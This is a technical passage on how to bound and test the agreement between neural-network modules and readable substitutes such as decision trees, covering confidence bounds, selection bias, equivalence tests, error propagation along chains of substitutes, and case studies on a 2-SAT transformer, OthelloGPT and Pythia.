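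In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) argued that papers on classification should routinely report a bound on the error rate, calculated from the test set. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) calculated such a bound for the agreement between a network and its replacement in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*. They wrote readable programs to replace the layers of a small network that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Their program for the first layer matched the network's layer on all 80,000 test formulas, but instead of an error rate of zero they report the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, 0.0000374.

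For the MNIST tree of Hada and colleagues, the error rates are consistent with 106 to 228 disagreements on the 10,000 test images, so the upper bound on the disagreement rate is between 1.24% and 2.54%.

### Images that helped to build or choose the tree

The binomial calculation assumes that the tree does not depend on the images used to test it. Training images violate this assumption because the algorithm fits the tree to them. A tree with enough leaves can give every training image its own leaf and agree with the module on all of them, however often the two disagree on other images.

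A tree and a network can agree much more often on training images than on new ones, as the CART tree for VGG16 shows. The tree's training error is 1.97% and the network's is 0.2%, so the two disagree on at most 2.17% of the 16,000 training images. An engineer who treated these images as held-out data would calculate an upper bound of about 2.4% on the disagreement rate for new images. On the test images, the tree's error is 21.2% and the network's is 6.79%, so they disagree on at least 14.4%.

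Using the test images to choose among finished trees has a similar but smaller effect. Suppose 20 trees all have a true disagreement rate of 3%. On 3,200 images, each would disagree with the module about 96 times, give or take 10. If the counts vary independently, the lowest will be about 78, or 2.4%. The probability that this tree's 95% upper bound falls below the true rate can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Trees from a single series of λ values probably make many of the same mistakes, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

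The standard correction for k candidates is to calculate each tree's bound with 0.05/k in place of 0.05. Each bound then fails with probability at most 0.05/k, so the probability that any of them fails is at most 0.05, even if the trees make the same mistakes. The bound for whichever tree the engineer picks is therefore valid. With 20 candidates, the bound for 100 disagreements in 3,200 images rises from 3.68% to 4.09%. For a tree with no disagreements, the bound is approximately ln(20k)/n, which is 0.19% for 20 candidates and 0.31% for 1,000. The number k has to include every tree whose test result could have influenced the choice, even if the engineer doesn't report it.

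Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, developed a correction that resamples the test data and accounts for how the candidates' results vary together. The resampling fails when a model's results are all the same, as they would be for a tree with no disagreements. For such cases they suggest a more cautious method, such as a Clopper–Pearson bound.

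In principle, the same correction covers training data if k is the number of trees the algorithm could have produced, but that number is enormous. The Fashion MNIST tree of Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán has 1,298 nonzero parameters. At 32 bits each, they allow 2⁴¹⁵³⁶ combinations, not counting the choice of features. Even if the tree had matched the module on all 60,000 training images, the corrected upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 38%.

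It is unclear whether the way Hada and colleagues selected their trees biased their results. They recommend choosing a tree by its validation accuracy, but they plot training and test errors for each λ. Any bias is probably small for VGG16, because they chose a sparser tree with a test error of 7.90% over the tree with the lowest test error, 7.62%.

### Fresh images need no true labels

A simpler remedy is to compare the chosen tree with the module on new images that were not used for fitting or selection. The ordinary bound then applies, because there is only one candidate. The images need no true labels, because the tree is compared only with the frozen module's outputs. With 30,000 unlabelled images and no disagreements, the bound would be 0.01%.

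The module can label any number of images, but the engineer still needs images drawn independently from D to test it. Hada and colleagues divided the available photographs of their 16 classes among the training, validation and test sets, so new photographs would have to come from another source, and the bound would then apply to that source.

Making a hundred slightly shifted copies of each test image doesn't solve the problem either, because the copies depend on one another. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. A simulation that sends a million data packets through one network in one run counts as a single trial. For the same reason, a thousand frames from one video provide much less evidence than a thousand separate photographs.

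In some problems, the data used to make a selection can safely be reused. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, study teams that pick the best-scoring version of a language model and then test whether an update improves on it. Luck inflates the chosen version's score, which makes the update look worse by comparison, so under their assumptions reuse doesn't raise the risk of approving a bad update. With trees, luck lowers the count of disagreements with the network, so reuse makes the two look closer to equivalent than they are.

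### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Researchers often argue that two methods perform equally well when a statistical test finds no significant difference between them. Such a test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence. A small experiment rarely produces strong evidence, so the test usually doesn't reject the assumption, whether or not it is true.

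A test of accuracy is also the wrong test for a tree and a module, because it doesn't measure how often they agree. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for checking whether changes that make a language model cheaper to run have also made it less accurate. The test uses only the inputs on which exactly one of the two models is right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these inputs is as likely to favour one model as the other, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

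The VGG16 tree is wrong on about 36 more test images than the network. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how many mistakes the two share. If the tree repeats all of the network's mistakes and adds 36 of its own, it changes 36 answers, and the one-sided p-value is about one in 69 billion. If they share no mistakes, the tree alone is wrong on 253 images and the network alone on 217, so the tree changes 470 answers and the p-value is about 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

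The "equivalence" test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) has both weaknesses. It compares a language model with a circuit, a small subnetwork that is supposed to carry out a particular task within the model. The test starts from the hypothesis that the two are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. A circuit passes if the data fail to refute this, which can happen because there are too few data or because gains and losses balance out. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference. All four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models still failed, and the only circuits that passed were two built into models by design.

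### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof:

1. Set a tolerance ε before looking at the results.
2. Take as the starting hypothesis that the disagreement rate is ε or more.
3. Count the disagreements x on n held-out images.
4. Calculate the probability of x or fewer disagreements if the rate were exactly ε.
5. If this probability is 5% or less, reject the hypothesis and conclude that the rate is below ε.

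The result is the same as checking whether the one-sided bound d_U is at or below ε. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that a test and an interval similarly give the same result for the difference between two training methods. That difference can be positive or negative, so their test needs a limit on each side, whereas a disagreement rate needs only an upper limit.

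| Held-out images | Tolerance | Most disagreements that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | none would be too many |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4 |
| 3,200 | 1% | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 83 |
| 3,200 | 5% | 139 |

The published error rates are enough to decide some cases, assuming the test images did not influence the choice of tree. With a tolerance of 1%, the VGG16 and MNIST trees both fail, even at the lowest disagreement counts their error rates allow. With a tolerance of 3%, the MNIST tree passes even at the highest count. With a tolerance of 5%, the VGG16 tree could pass or fail, depending on the actual count.

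A failed test does not show that the tree and the module differ by more than the tolerance, because the test may have used too few images. With a tolerance of 1%, a test on 200 images fails even if the two agree on every image. Passing takes at least 299 images with no disagreements. Even 1,000 images can be too few. A tree with a true disagreement rate of 0.5% would pass only 44% of the time with 1,000 images, compared with about 94% with 3,200.

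Knopov and Shvai had too few training runs to show that two training methods were equivalent. The methods' scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but a test for equivalence within 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. With only two runs per method, such a test certified equivalence about 3% of the time in simulations. An 80% chance of certifying it would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

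### Choosing the tolerance

Krishnamachari advises researchers to declare the tolerance in advance and to base it on a practical criterion instead of a round number. For a hybrid that replaces the original network, the criterion can be how much work a changed answer creates. Suppose a system sorts a million images a day, each changed answer takes a clerk one minute to deal with, and the clerks together have 20 hours a day for this. They can handle 1,200 changed answers a day, so the tolerance is 0.12%. Showing that a tree meets this tolerance takes about 2,500 test images if there are no disagreements, and more if there are a few.

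Some changes do more harm than others. For example, mistaking a fire engine for a sports car might matter even if mistaking a husky for a wolf does not. The engineer can multiply the rate of each kind of change by the harm it does and limit the total. A change that corrects one of the network's mistakes may be a benefit.

If the tree is meant to explain the network, every disagreement matters, because the tree's path then leads to an answer the network did not give. If it is meant to explain the network's mistakes, the tolerated rate of disagreement must also be well below the network's error rate, so the MNIST tree is unsuitable for this purpose.

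It makes little sense to require closer agreement than the network has with itself. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a language model's answers often change even when nobody has modified it to run faster. Image classifiers may be much more stable, since none of the 34 full-precision conversions in Rane's control experiment changed an answer.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest tolerance that the data would support instead of fixing one. For a disagreement rate, this is d_U, which readers can compare with the tolerance their own use requires. But an engineer who sees a bound of 3.68% and then declares the tree equivalent within 3.7% has shown nothing beyond the bound, since every tree passes a tolerance chosen this way.

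### Disagreements concentrated in a few inputs

A tree like the one that never outputs "goldfish" can still pass an equivalence test if the class is rare enough. Suppose a tree disagrees with the module on 100 of 10,000 images. The upper bound is 1.18%, which meets a tolerance of 1.5%. The same 100 disagreements could be distributed as follows, first by class and then by the module's margin (the gap between its top two probabilities):

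| Group of images | Images | Disagreements | Rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.18% |
| Rare class | 100 | 60 | 60% | 68% |
| All other classes | 9,900 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.53% |
| Margin below 0.2 | 400 | 72 | 18% | 21% |
| Margin of 0.2 or more | 9,600 | 28 | 0.3% | 0.40% |

The tree gives a different answer from the part it replaced on most images of the rare class, perhaps because it has no leaf for them. This is hard to see in the overall disagreement rate because the class makes up only 1% of the images, but that rate will rise if the class becomes more common in use.

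Checking each class separately takes many more images. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age groups and sexes in drug trials, but n is then the size of the subgroup. For one class of the VGG16 test set, 200 images without a disagreement give a bound of 1.5%. If all 16 bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, the correction for multiple comparisons raises each to 2.8%. Lowering them all to 1% would take 574 images per class without a disagreement, or 9,184 in total. The images still need no true labels if the engineer groups them by the module's answer.

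Disagreements at small margins are easier to excuse, because the module gives its top two answers nearly equal probabilities there. A disagreement where the module gives its answer a probability of 0.99 is more worrying, because the tree has probably missed something that the module relies on. However, ambiguous images may be the ones a user wants explained, and in this example the tree disagrees with the module on almost one in five of them.

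### Figures to report

A claim that a tree is approximately functionally equivalent to a module should include:

- the tolerance, the reason for it, and whether the engineer set it before seeing the results
- the number of held-out images, their source, and the number of disagreements
- the one-sided 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate
- the number of trees compared, and whether these images influenced the choice
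- the number of images and disagreements for each class that the module outputs, with an upper bound for the worst class
- the number of disagreements at small and large margins
- where true labels exist, how many disagreements corrected a mistake, introduced one, or replaced one wrong answer with another

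## Replacing parts in the middle of a network

In the image classifiers, the tree replaced the last part of the network, so the tree's prediction was also the hybrid's prediction. A module in the middle passes its output to later layers. If G stands for everything after the module, the network is f(x) = G(M(F(x))) and the hybrid is G(T(F(x))). The tree has to produce activations instead of a label, and its effect on the final prediction depends on how G processes the tree's errors.

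Suppose the module outputs a single number h, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(10h − 20). If the module outputs 2.5 and the tree outputs 2.4, the neuron's activation is 4 instead of 5, so an error of 0.1 has grown to 1. If the module outputs 1 and the tree outputs 1.1, the neuron's activation is 0 in both cases and the error disappears. A tree that copies activations roughly may therefore change fewer of the network's answers than a more precise one. To find out how many answers a tree changes, the engineer has to run the rest of the network on the tree's output.

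Most experiments of this kind use transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or moves in a game, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer contains attention, which copies information from one token to another, and a small fully connected network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's numbers instead of overwriting them, so the network still partly works when an MLP outputs only zeros.

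A single small tree can't output hundreds of activations that vary independently. One remedy is to fit a separate tree to each neuron. Another is to record only whether each neuron is on or off, which turns the problem back into classification but discards information. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, measured how much this loses in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The on/off states were about as good as the exact activations (79.2% against 78.8%) at predicting whether a token needed more than a linear function from the MLP. But they explained only 22% of the variation in the size of the MLP's correction, compared with 36% for the exact activations.

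### Four axioms

Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, the later version of their paper on the 2-SAT solver, give four conditions that a set of substitutes should meet. They call these conditions axioms. The substitutes are readable programs, which may include decision trees, and they work on symbols such as "on" and "off" instead of activations. Two kinds of maps translate between the two:

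- αᵢ turns the activations after part i of the network into symbols. For example, it might turn any activation above 0.5 into "on".
- γᵢ turns symbols back into activations. It might turn "on" into 2 and "off" into 0.

Going through both maps usually changes the activation. In this example, 1.7 becomes "on" and then 2.

Cut the network into parts M₁, …, Mₖ with substitutes T₁, …, Tₖ. Write Fᵢ(x) for the activations after part i and Gᵢ for the rest of the network, so f(x) = Gᵢ(Fᵢ(x)) for every i, and F₀(x) = x. Write Sᵢ(x) for the symbols that come out when the first i substitutes run one after another, starting from α₀(x). Each axiom must hold for every part i, with x drawn from a distribution D:

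- **Prefix equivalence:** the first i substitutes, run as a chain, give the same symbols as the network.
  Pr[αᵢ(Fᵢ(x)) = Sᵢ(x)] ≥ 1 − ε
- **Component equivalence:** substitute i gives the same symbols as part i when it starts from the network's own activations.
  Pr[αᵢ(Fᵢ(x)) = Tᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Fᵢ₋₁(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε
- **Prefix replaceability:** putting the chain of the first i substitutes into the network leaves the final answer unchanged.
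  Pr[f(x) = Gᵢ(γᵢ(Sᵢ(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε
- **Component replaceability:** putting only substitute i into the network leaves the final answer unchanged.
  Pr[f(x) = Gᵢ(γᵢ(Tᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Fᵢ₋₁(x)))))] ≥ 1 − ε

When a tree replaces the last part of a network and reads the activations directly, the maps leave their inputs unchanged and no layers follow. Component equivalence and component replaceability then both reduce to d ≤ ε, the definition of approximate functional equivalence. In the middle of a network, the two can differ widely, because G's output may barely change when a symbol is wrong, or may depend on details that the symbols leave out.

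Checking the axioms, like measuring the disagreement rate, requires only unlabelled inputs and a count of the mismatches. Each ε that Palumbo and colleagues report is a Clopper–Pearson upper bound.

### How errors add up

Suppose an engineer has tested k substitutes separately, and each gives the wrong symbols on at most a share ε of inputs. Take an input on which all of them passed their own tests. T₁ gives the network's symbols, so T₂ receives the same symbols as in its own test and also gives the right ones, and so on to the end of the chain. The chain can therefore be wrong only on inputs where at least one substitute failed its own test, and these make up at most

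ε + ε + … + ε = kε

of all inputs.

With ten parts and an ε of 1%, the chain can be wrong on up to 10% of inputs, which happens if every substitute fails on different inputs and no later one corrects the error. If the failures are independent, at least one substitute fails on 9.6% of inputs. If they all fall on the same inputs, the chain is wrong on at most 1%. Palumbo and colleagues prove the same bound and point out that it becomes useless once there are 1/ε parts, or 100 when ε is 1%. Measuring the error of the whole chain, as the prefix axioms require, gives a more accurate figure.

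No such bound holds for replaceability in general. Suppose that on every image of a nine, M₁ outputs 1, and M₂ answers "9" for any positive number. T₁ outputs 2 instead of 1, but M₂ still answers "9", so replacing M₁ alone doesn't change the answer. T₂ answers "9" for 1 and "4" for 2. Replacing M₂ alone doesn't change the answer because M₁ never outputs 2. If both are replaced, the network answers "4" for every nine. Testing each replacement separately misses this error because M₂ gives the same answer for 1 and 2, but T₂ does not. Palumbo and colleagues could derive a kε bound for replaceability only by assuming that every part of the network is invertible and that γᵢ exactly reverses αᵢ.

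Redundancy can hide errors in a similar way. If two parts of a network carry the same information in parallel, a bad substitute for one may not change the network's output, because later layers can use the other. Palumbo and colleagues propose a test that replaces arbitrary combinations of parts, but say it can't yet be run efficiently.

The argument for kε also requires discrete outputs. A substitute that outputs real numbers is usually slightly wrong on every input, so almost no outputs match exactly and the bound is uninformative. Each later substitute also receives slightly different inputs from those it was tested on, so passing its test doesn't guarantee how it will behave in the chain.

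For real numbers, the size of the error matters instead. Suppose that each part of the network stretches a difference between two inputs by at most a factor L, and that each substitute stays within δ of the part it replaces, even on the slightly wrong inputs it receives in the chain. If eᵢ is the error after i parts, then

eᵢ ≤ L · eᵢ₋₁ + δ, and so eₖ ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With L = 2, the combined error from ten substitutes can reach 1,023δ, but with L = ½ it stays below 2δ however many substitutes there are. The label can't change as long as the error in every final score is less than half the gap between the two highest scores. Small numerical errors can therefore occur on every input without changing any labels, or they can grow until they change many.

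Palumbo and colleagues saw the first outcome when they tested an existing interpretation of a small transformer that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to the interpretation, the network represents the numbers as sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. After rounding to one decimal place, the interpretation's intermediate values essentially never matched the network's, and ε was 1. Yet putting the interpretation's steps into the network changed none of the answers on the test set. Palumbo and colleagues therefore count two intermediate states as equal if they have the same effect on everything downstream. They concede that this makes the equivalence axioms a weaker check of what happens inside the network.

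### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

Solving a 2-SAT problem means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "this or that". For example, setting x₀ to true and both x₁ and x₂ to false satisfies "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. The model classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

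They divided the network into three parts:

1. The first layer reads the formula. At the end of each clause, its attention goes mostly to the two variables in that clause. The substitute is a program that returns the list of clauses.
2. The second layer, up to the hidden neurons of its MLP, tries out assignments. Five variables have 32 possible assignments of true and false, and most of the important neurons switch on when certain assignments satisfy the formula.
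3. The output step answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. The substitute is a logical OR.

Only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons in the second layer have a noticeable effect on the answer. For each one, Palumbo and colleagues trained a decision tree with at most four leaves to predict whether the neuron's activation exceeds 0.5. The tree's inputs are not the neuron's own inputs but 32 yes/no features, each indicating whether a particular assignment satisfies the formula. One tree, for instance, predicts an activation above 0.5 if the assignment TTFFF (x₀ and x₁ true, the rest false) satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not. Larger trees predicted the neurons hardly any better.

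They also tried simpler rules without "not". Under these rules, a neuron switches on if at least one of a few listed assignments satisfies the formula. The table gives ε for both versions.

| Part replaced | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.18% | 4.18% |
| 2. Neurons, with trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
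| 2. Neurons, with "or" rules | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| 3. Output, after the trees | 1.28% | 0.43% | 1.28% | 0.43% |
| 3. Output, after the "or" rules | 0.29% | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.43% |

Although the program for the first part matched the network's clauses perfectly, replacing the first layer with it still changed about 4% of the answers. The map γ₁ writes a standard set of activations for each clause and average values everywhere else, so it erases any other information the layer had stored, and the later layers evidently used some of that information. The match is perfect only if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause. If the order has to match too, ε is 84.9%.

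The trees show the opposite pattern. On about 18% of formulas, at least one of the 34 trees gives the wrong state for its neuron, yet the final answer changes on only about 1%. Individual trees are wrong less often than 18% of the time. Their average error rate must be at least 0.5%, and would be about 0.6% if they failed independently. Most of these errors don't change the final answer because the output step needs only one active neuron to answer "satisfiable", and several neurons often respond to the same formula.

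The "or" rules predict the neurons much worse than the trees do but change fewer of the network's answers. This is because the 34 published rules together mention all 32 assignments, so the complete program answers "satisfiable" exactly when some assignment works. It solves every formula correctly, which makes it an excellent replacement for the network, but it reproduces none of the network's mistakes. The two disagree only when the network is wrong, so the ε of 0.29% is close to the network's error rate of 0.24%.

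The trees miss some satisfiable formulas. If only the assignment TFTFF satisfies a formula, no tree switches its neuron on, so the program wrongly classifies the formula as unsatisfiable. Also, one rule requires that TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF doesn't, and another requires the reverse. If those two assignments are the only ones that satisfy a formula, neither rule's neuron switches on.

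These results also depend on γ₂, which sets every active neuron to 2, although α₂ already counts an activation above 0.5 as "on". Without this amplification, the trees change about 25% of the answers and the "or" rules change 13.5%. The second layer's attention lowers the score for "satisfiable" by up to 6 points, and a neuron raises it by roughly three times its activation. A neuron at 0.5 therefore adds only about 1.5 points, far too little to change the answer alone. In the original network, several moderately active neurons can change it together, so the substitute reaches the same answers partly by giving individual neurons higher activations than the network does.

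To see how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues damaged the first program on purpose by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this corrupted almost 10% of the formulas. The upper bounds on disagreement along the chain then changed as follows:

| Chain of substitutes | Original | With damaged clauses |
|---|---|---|
| After part 1 | 0.004% | 9.55% |
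| After part 2 | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| After part 3 | 1.28% | 3.15% |

Adding up the component errors in the damaged version gives a worst case of about 28% for the whole chain, nine times the measured 3.15%. The component scores of parts 2 and 3 did not change, because their tests always start from the network's own activations. An engineer who looked only at those scores would not notice that the final answers had become less reliable.

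### Trees for the neurons of OthelloGPT

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that receives only the list of moves so far and predicts which moves are legal next. More than 99% of its predicted moves are legal. Earlier research found that its activations encode the state of each square, and that a weighted sum of the activations in the later layers recovers this state with over 99% accuracy.

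In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression tree of depth 4 to each MLP neuron, using positions from 6,000 games. Each tree has at most 16 leaves, and each leaf holds a predicted activation. Each split uses one of 320 yes/no features, which record whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the player's disc, holds the opponent's disc, was played last, or had its disc flipped by the last move.

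They judged the fit by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²,

where a is the true activation, â the tree's prediction and ā the average activation. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had an R² above 0.7. This is a loose standard for a copy. At an R² of 0.7, the typical error is √0.3, or about 55% of the neuron's standard deviation.

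Singh and colleagues then replaced every neuron whose tree had an R² above 0.7 with that tree, first in one layer and then in more and more layers, working from either end of the network and leaving out the final layer. For comparison, they removed the same neurons or fixed each at its average activation. They plot the results without giving exact figures in the text. With the trees, the accuracy of the predicted moves stayed high, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new outputs stayed low. This divergence can be used here because the original final layers still produce the probabilities, which are never zero. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons or used their averages, especially in layers 5 and 6.

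The comparison with removal is needed because a network may not use the neurons that the trees replace, though this one clearly does. Replacing each neuron's output with its average is a second control, which keeps the neuron's usual output but discards everything that depends on the position. The trees must therefore supply information about the position that later layers use, even though they copy the activations only roughly.

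However, the trees replaced only some of the MLP neurons. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 fell short of the threshold and were left unchanged, and all the attention was also left unchanged. These parts may have made up for some of the trees' errors.

The trees also take the true board as input, which a separate program computes from the rules of the game, instead of the activations that the neurons receive. If OthelloGPT represents a square incorrectly, the mistake can affect the original neuron but not the tree that replaces it. An error from a tree in layer 2 also can't reach a tree in layer 5, because both take their inputs from the same correct board. Replacing several layers at once therefore doesn't test how errors build up along a chain of trees. Singh and colleagues found that trees fitted to the board as read from the network's activations performed about equally well, but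 their substitution experiments used the true board.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues used the trees to find neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a diagonal line, and set those neurons to zero. The move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the first group of positions and 1.5% of the second. The trees had identified neurons that contribute to the right moves, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them. The researchers infer that the network also has other ways of predicting these moves.

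### Fewer exact rules in deeper layers

Single neurons may be a poor choice of unit, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) therefore first replaced the MLPs of a smaller Othello network, which has six layers and plays on a 6 × 6 board, with transcoders. A transcoder imitates an MLP but has many more hidden units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each transcoder here has 8,192 features, although most never activate. When one MLP was replaced at a time, the accuracy of the predicted moves stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, compared with 99.62% for the original network.

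Zhang then fitted trees of depth up to 10 that predict whether each feature is active, using about 700 yes/no descriptions of the game. The trees' F₁ scores were as follows:

| Layer | Features analysed | F₁ above 0.99 | F₁ above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

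In layer 0, many features follow trivial rules, such as "nobody has played on square 27 or square 22 yet". Deeper layers have to compute which moves are legal, which depends on lines of discs in eight directions, and almost none of their features has a near-perfect tree. But the share of features with a tree that meets the looser threshold falls only until layer 3, then rises. Trees can predict most features in the last layer fairly well, but Zhang notes that these trees are deep and hard to understand.

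Singh and colleagues found the reverse order, with the most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 of their eight-layer network. The two studies differ in board size, in the units they analysed and in how they scored the trees, but the difference in the trees' inputs may matter most. Zhang's inputs include a history of earlier moves, which suits the simple features of layer 0, while those of Singh and colleagues cover only the current board and the last move.

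Zhang also fitted random forests of 100 trees to test whether single trees were too weak. A single tree and a forest both scored above 0.9 for 70.9% of the transcoder features, only the forest did for 13.3%, and neither did for 13.1%. Zhang concludes that this last group requires better descriptions of the game, not a stronger learning algorithm.

Zhang put only the transcoders into the network, not the trees, so the accuracy of 99.3–99.6% doesn't measure how well the trees would work as replacements. Zhang also switched individual features off and on, all within a single game. Switching off nine features in layer 4 that concern an opponent's disc on one square raised the probability of a particular move from 0.02% to 7.37%. That move would be legal only without the disc. The same kind of change in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, possibly because other features carry the same information.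 For this reason, a bad tree in those layers could pass a component test.

### Explanations in words as substitutes

Language has no equivalent of the Othello board, a complete and correct list of facts from which a tree could choose its tests. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used sentences instead. Working at the research group EleutherAI, they replaced part of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters:

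1. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to imitate the MLP, with 32 features active for each token.
2. A language model looked at texts in which a feature was active and wrote a one-sentence explanation of it.
3. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, read the explanation and a new text, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token.
4. Paulo and Belrose rescaled these ratings so that each feature was active about as often and as strongly as in the real transcoder.
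5. They kept the 32 highest values, and the transcoder's output weights turned them into activations for the rest of Pythia.

They measured the result by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The original model had a loss of 3.19 nats per token, or a typical probability of about 4%. Since increases in loss are hard to interpret, they compared each modified model with versions of Pythia saved earlier in its training.

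Replacing the MLP with the transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a Pythia trained on 25% of the data. When explanations also determined all the features, the loss matched a Pythia trained on 10–15% of the data. This was about as bad as setting the output to zero, so the explanations added almost nothing. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only a random selection of features, the result was worse than setting the output to zero. Without the rescaling in step 4, the model performed as if it had hardly been trained. The model did do better than with the output set to zero when they rescaled the ratings using the real distribution of activations instead of an estimate from a limited sample.

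The main problem was false alarms. A rater that correctly recognised inactive features 99% of the time would still wrongly mark about 330 of the 32,768 features as active on each token, ten times the number that really are. The actual figure was around 80%, which means more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Rescaling removes most of them but also switches off many features that should be active. An explanation can therefore seem accurate when a person checks it on a few examples but still be far too vague to replace the feature.

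The test also required 327 million ratings for 10,000 texts. Paulo and Belrose replaced only one MLP because they expected that rewriting all of them would make the model unusable.

Researchers tried more precise substitutes in 2026. *Darkness Visible* gives readable pseudocode for 27 neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, which indicate what kind of processing a token receives. The knowledge is spread over about 3,040 other neurons that the pseudocode doesn't explain, and the paper describes the pseudocode as diagnostic, not causal. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a tool that would explain several layers at once in words, but presents it as work in progress.

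*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) comes closest to replacing a module with a tree. It searches for short programs that reproduce the attention patterns of individual attention heads, the units that select which tokens to copy information from. It then picks the best program for each head and runs it in the head's place. The paper reports that programs can replace a substantial fraction of the heads in current language models without greatly changing the models' behaviour. Attention heads are probably easier to replace than MLPs, because a program for a head only has to compute how much weight to give each earlier token, and the original network still supplies the information that the head copies.

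## Inputs unlike those the tree was fitted to

A disagreement rate holds only for the distribution D that supplied the test inputs. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán think this is enough in practice, because they regard the training and test data as an indirect estimate of the region that real data occupy. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Real inputs fill only a tiny region of the space of possible inputs.
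2. The training and test data are a sample from that region.
3. Future inputs will come from the same region.
4. A tree that agrees with the module on the data will therefore agree with it on the inputs that matter.

They don't state the assumption about future inputs, but the conclusion depends on it.

### From the data to future inputs

The region is a tiny fraction of all possible images, but it can still be far larger than any data set. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. If handwritten digits varied in only ten independent ways, with ten distinguishable values for each, there would be ten billion kinds of digit. MNIST's 70,000 images could include at most 0.0007% of them.

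A random sample can still be used to put an upper limit on how often the tree and the module disagree, through the binomial bound, without covering the whole region. But it may contain no rare inputs. A kind of image that makes up one in 100,000 has about an even chance of being absent from all 70,000 MNIST images. Data sets are also rarely random samples of everything that users will photograph. If nearly all the goldfish in the VGG16 training photographs are in bowls, as seems likely, the data provide little evidence of how the tree and the module treat a goldfish in a pond.

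The assumption about future inputs is the weakest. Researchers call a change in the distribution of inputs a distribution shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of self-driving cars in new cities and medical models moved to another hospital. Even a change in how often each kind of input occurs can matter. The tree in the earlier example disagreed with the module on 60% of a rare class and 0.4% of everything else, for an overall rate of 1%. If that class grew from 1% to 20% of the inputs, the overall rate would rise to 12.3%.

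In general, if d is the disagreement rate on the old distribution D and d′ the rate on a new distribution D′, then

d′ ≤ d + TV(D, D′),

because the total variation limits how much the probability of any set of inputs can change, including the set on which the two models disagree. This guarantee is useful only for small shifts. A new camera that slightly changes every image can bring the total variation close to 1. Only the feature vectors count, though, since the tree and the module both receive z instead of the image. A strange image with a familiar feature vector causes no new disagreement.

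In practice, the tree needs to match the network only on the inputs it will receive in use. If nobody ever gives the network an image of static, it makes no difference what the tree would answer. This is a good reason not to demand exact equality, but an engineer can rely on it only if they know which inputs will occur.

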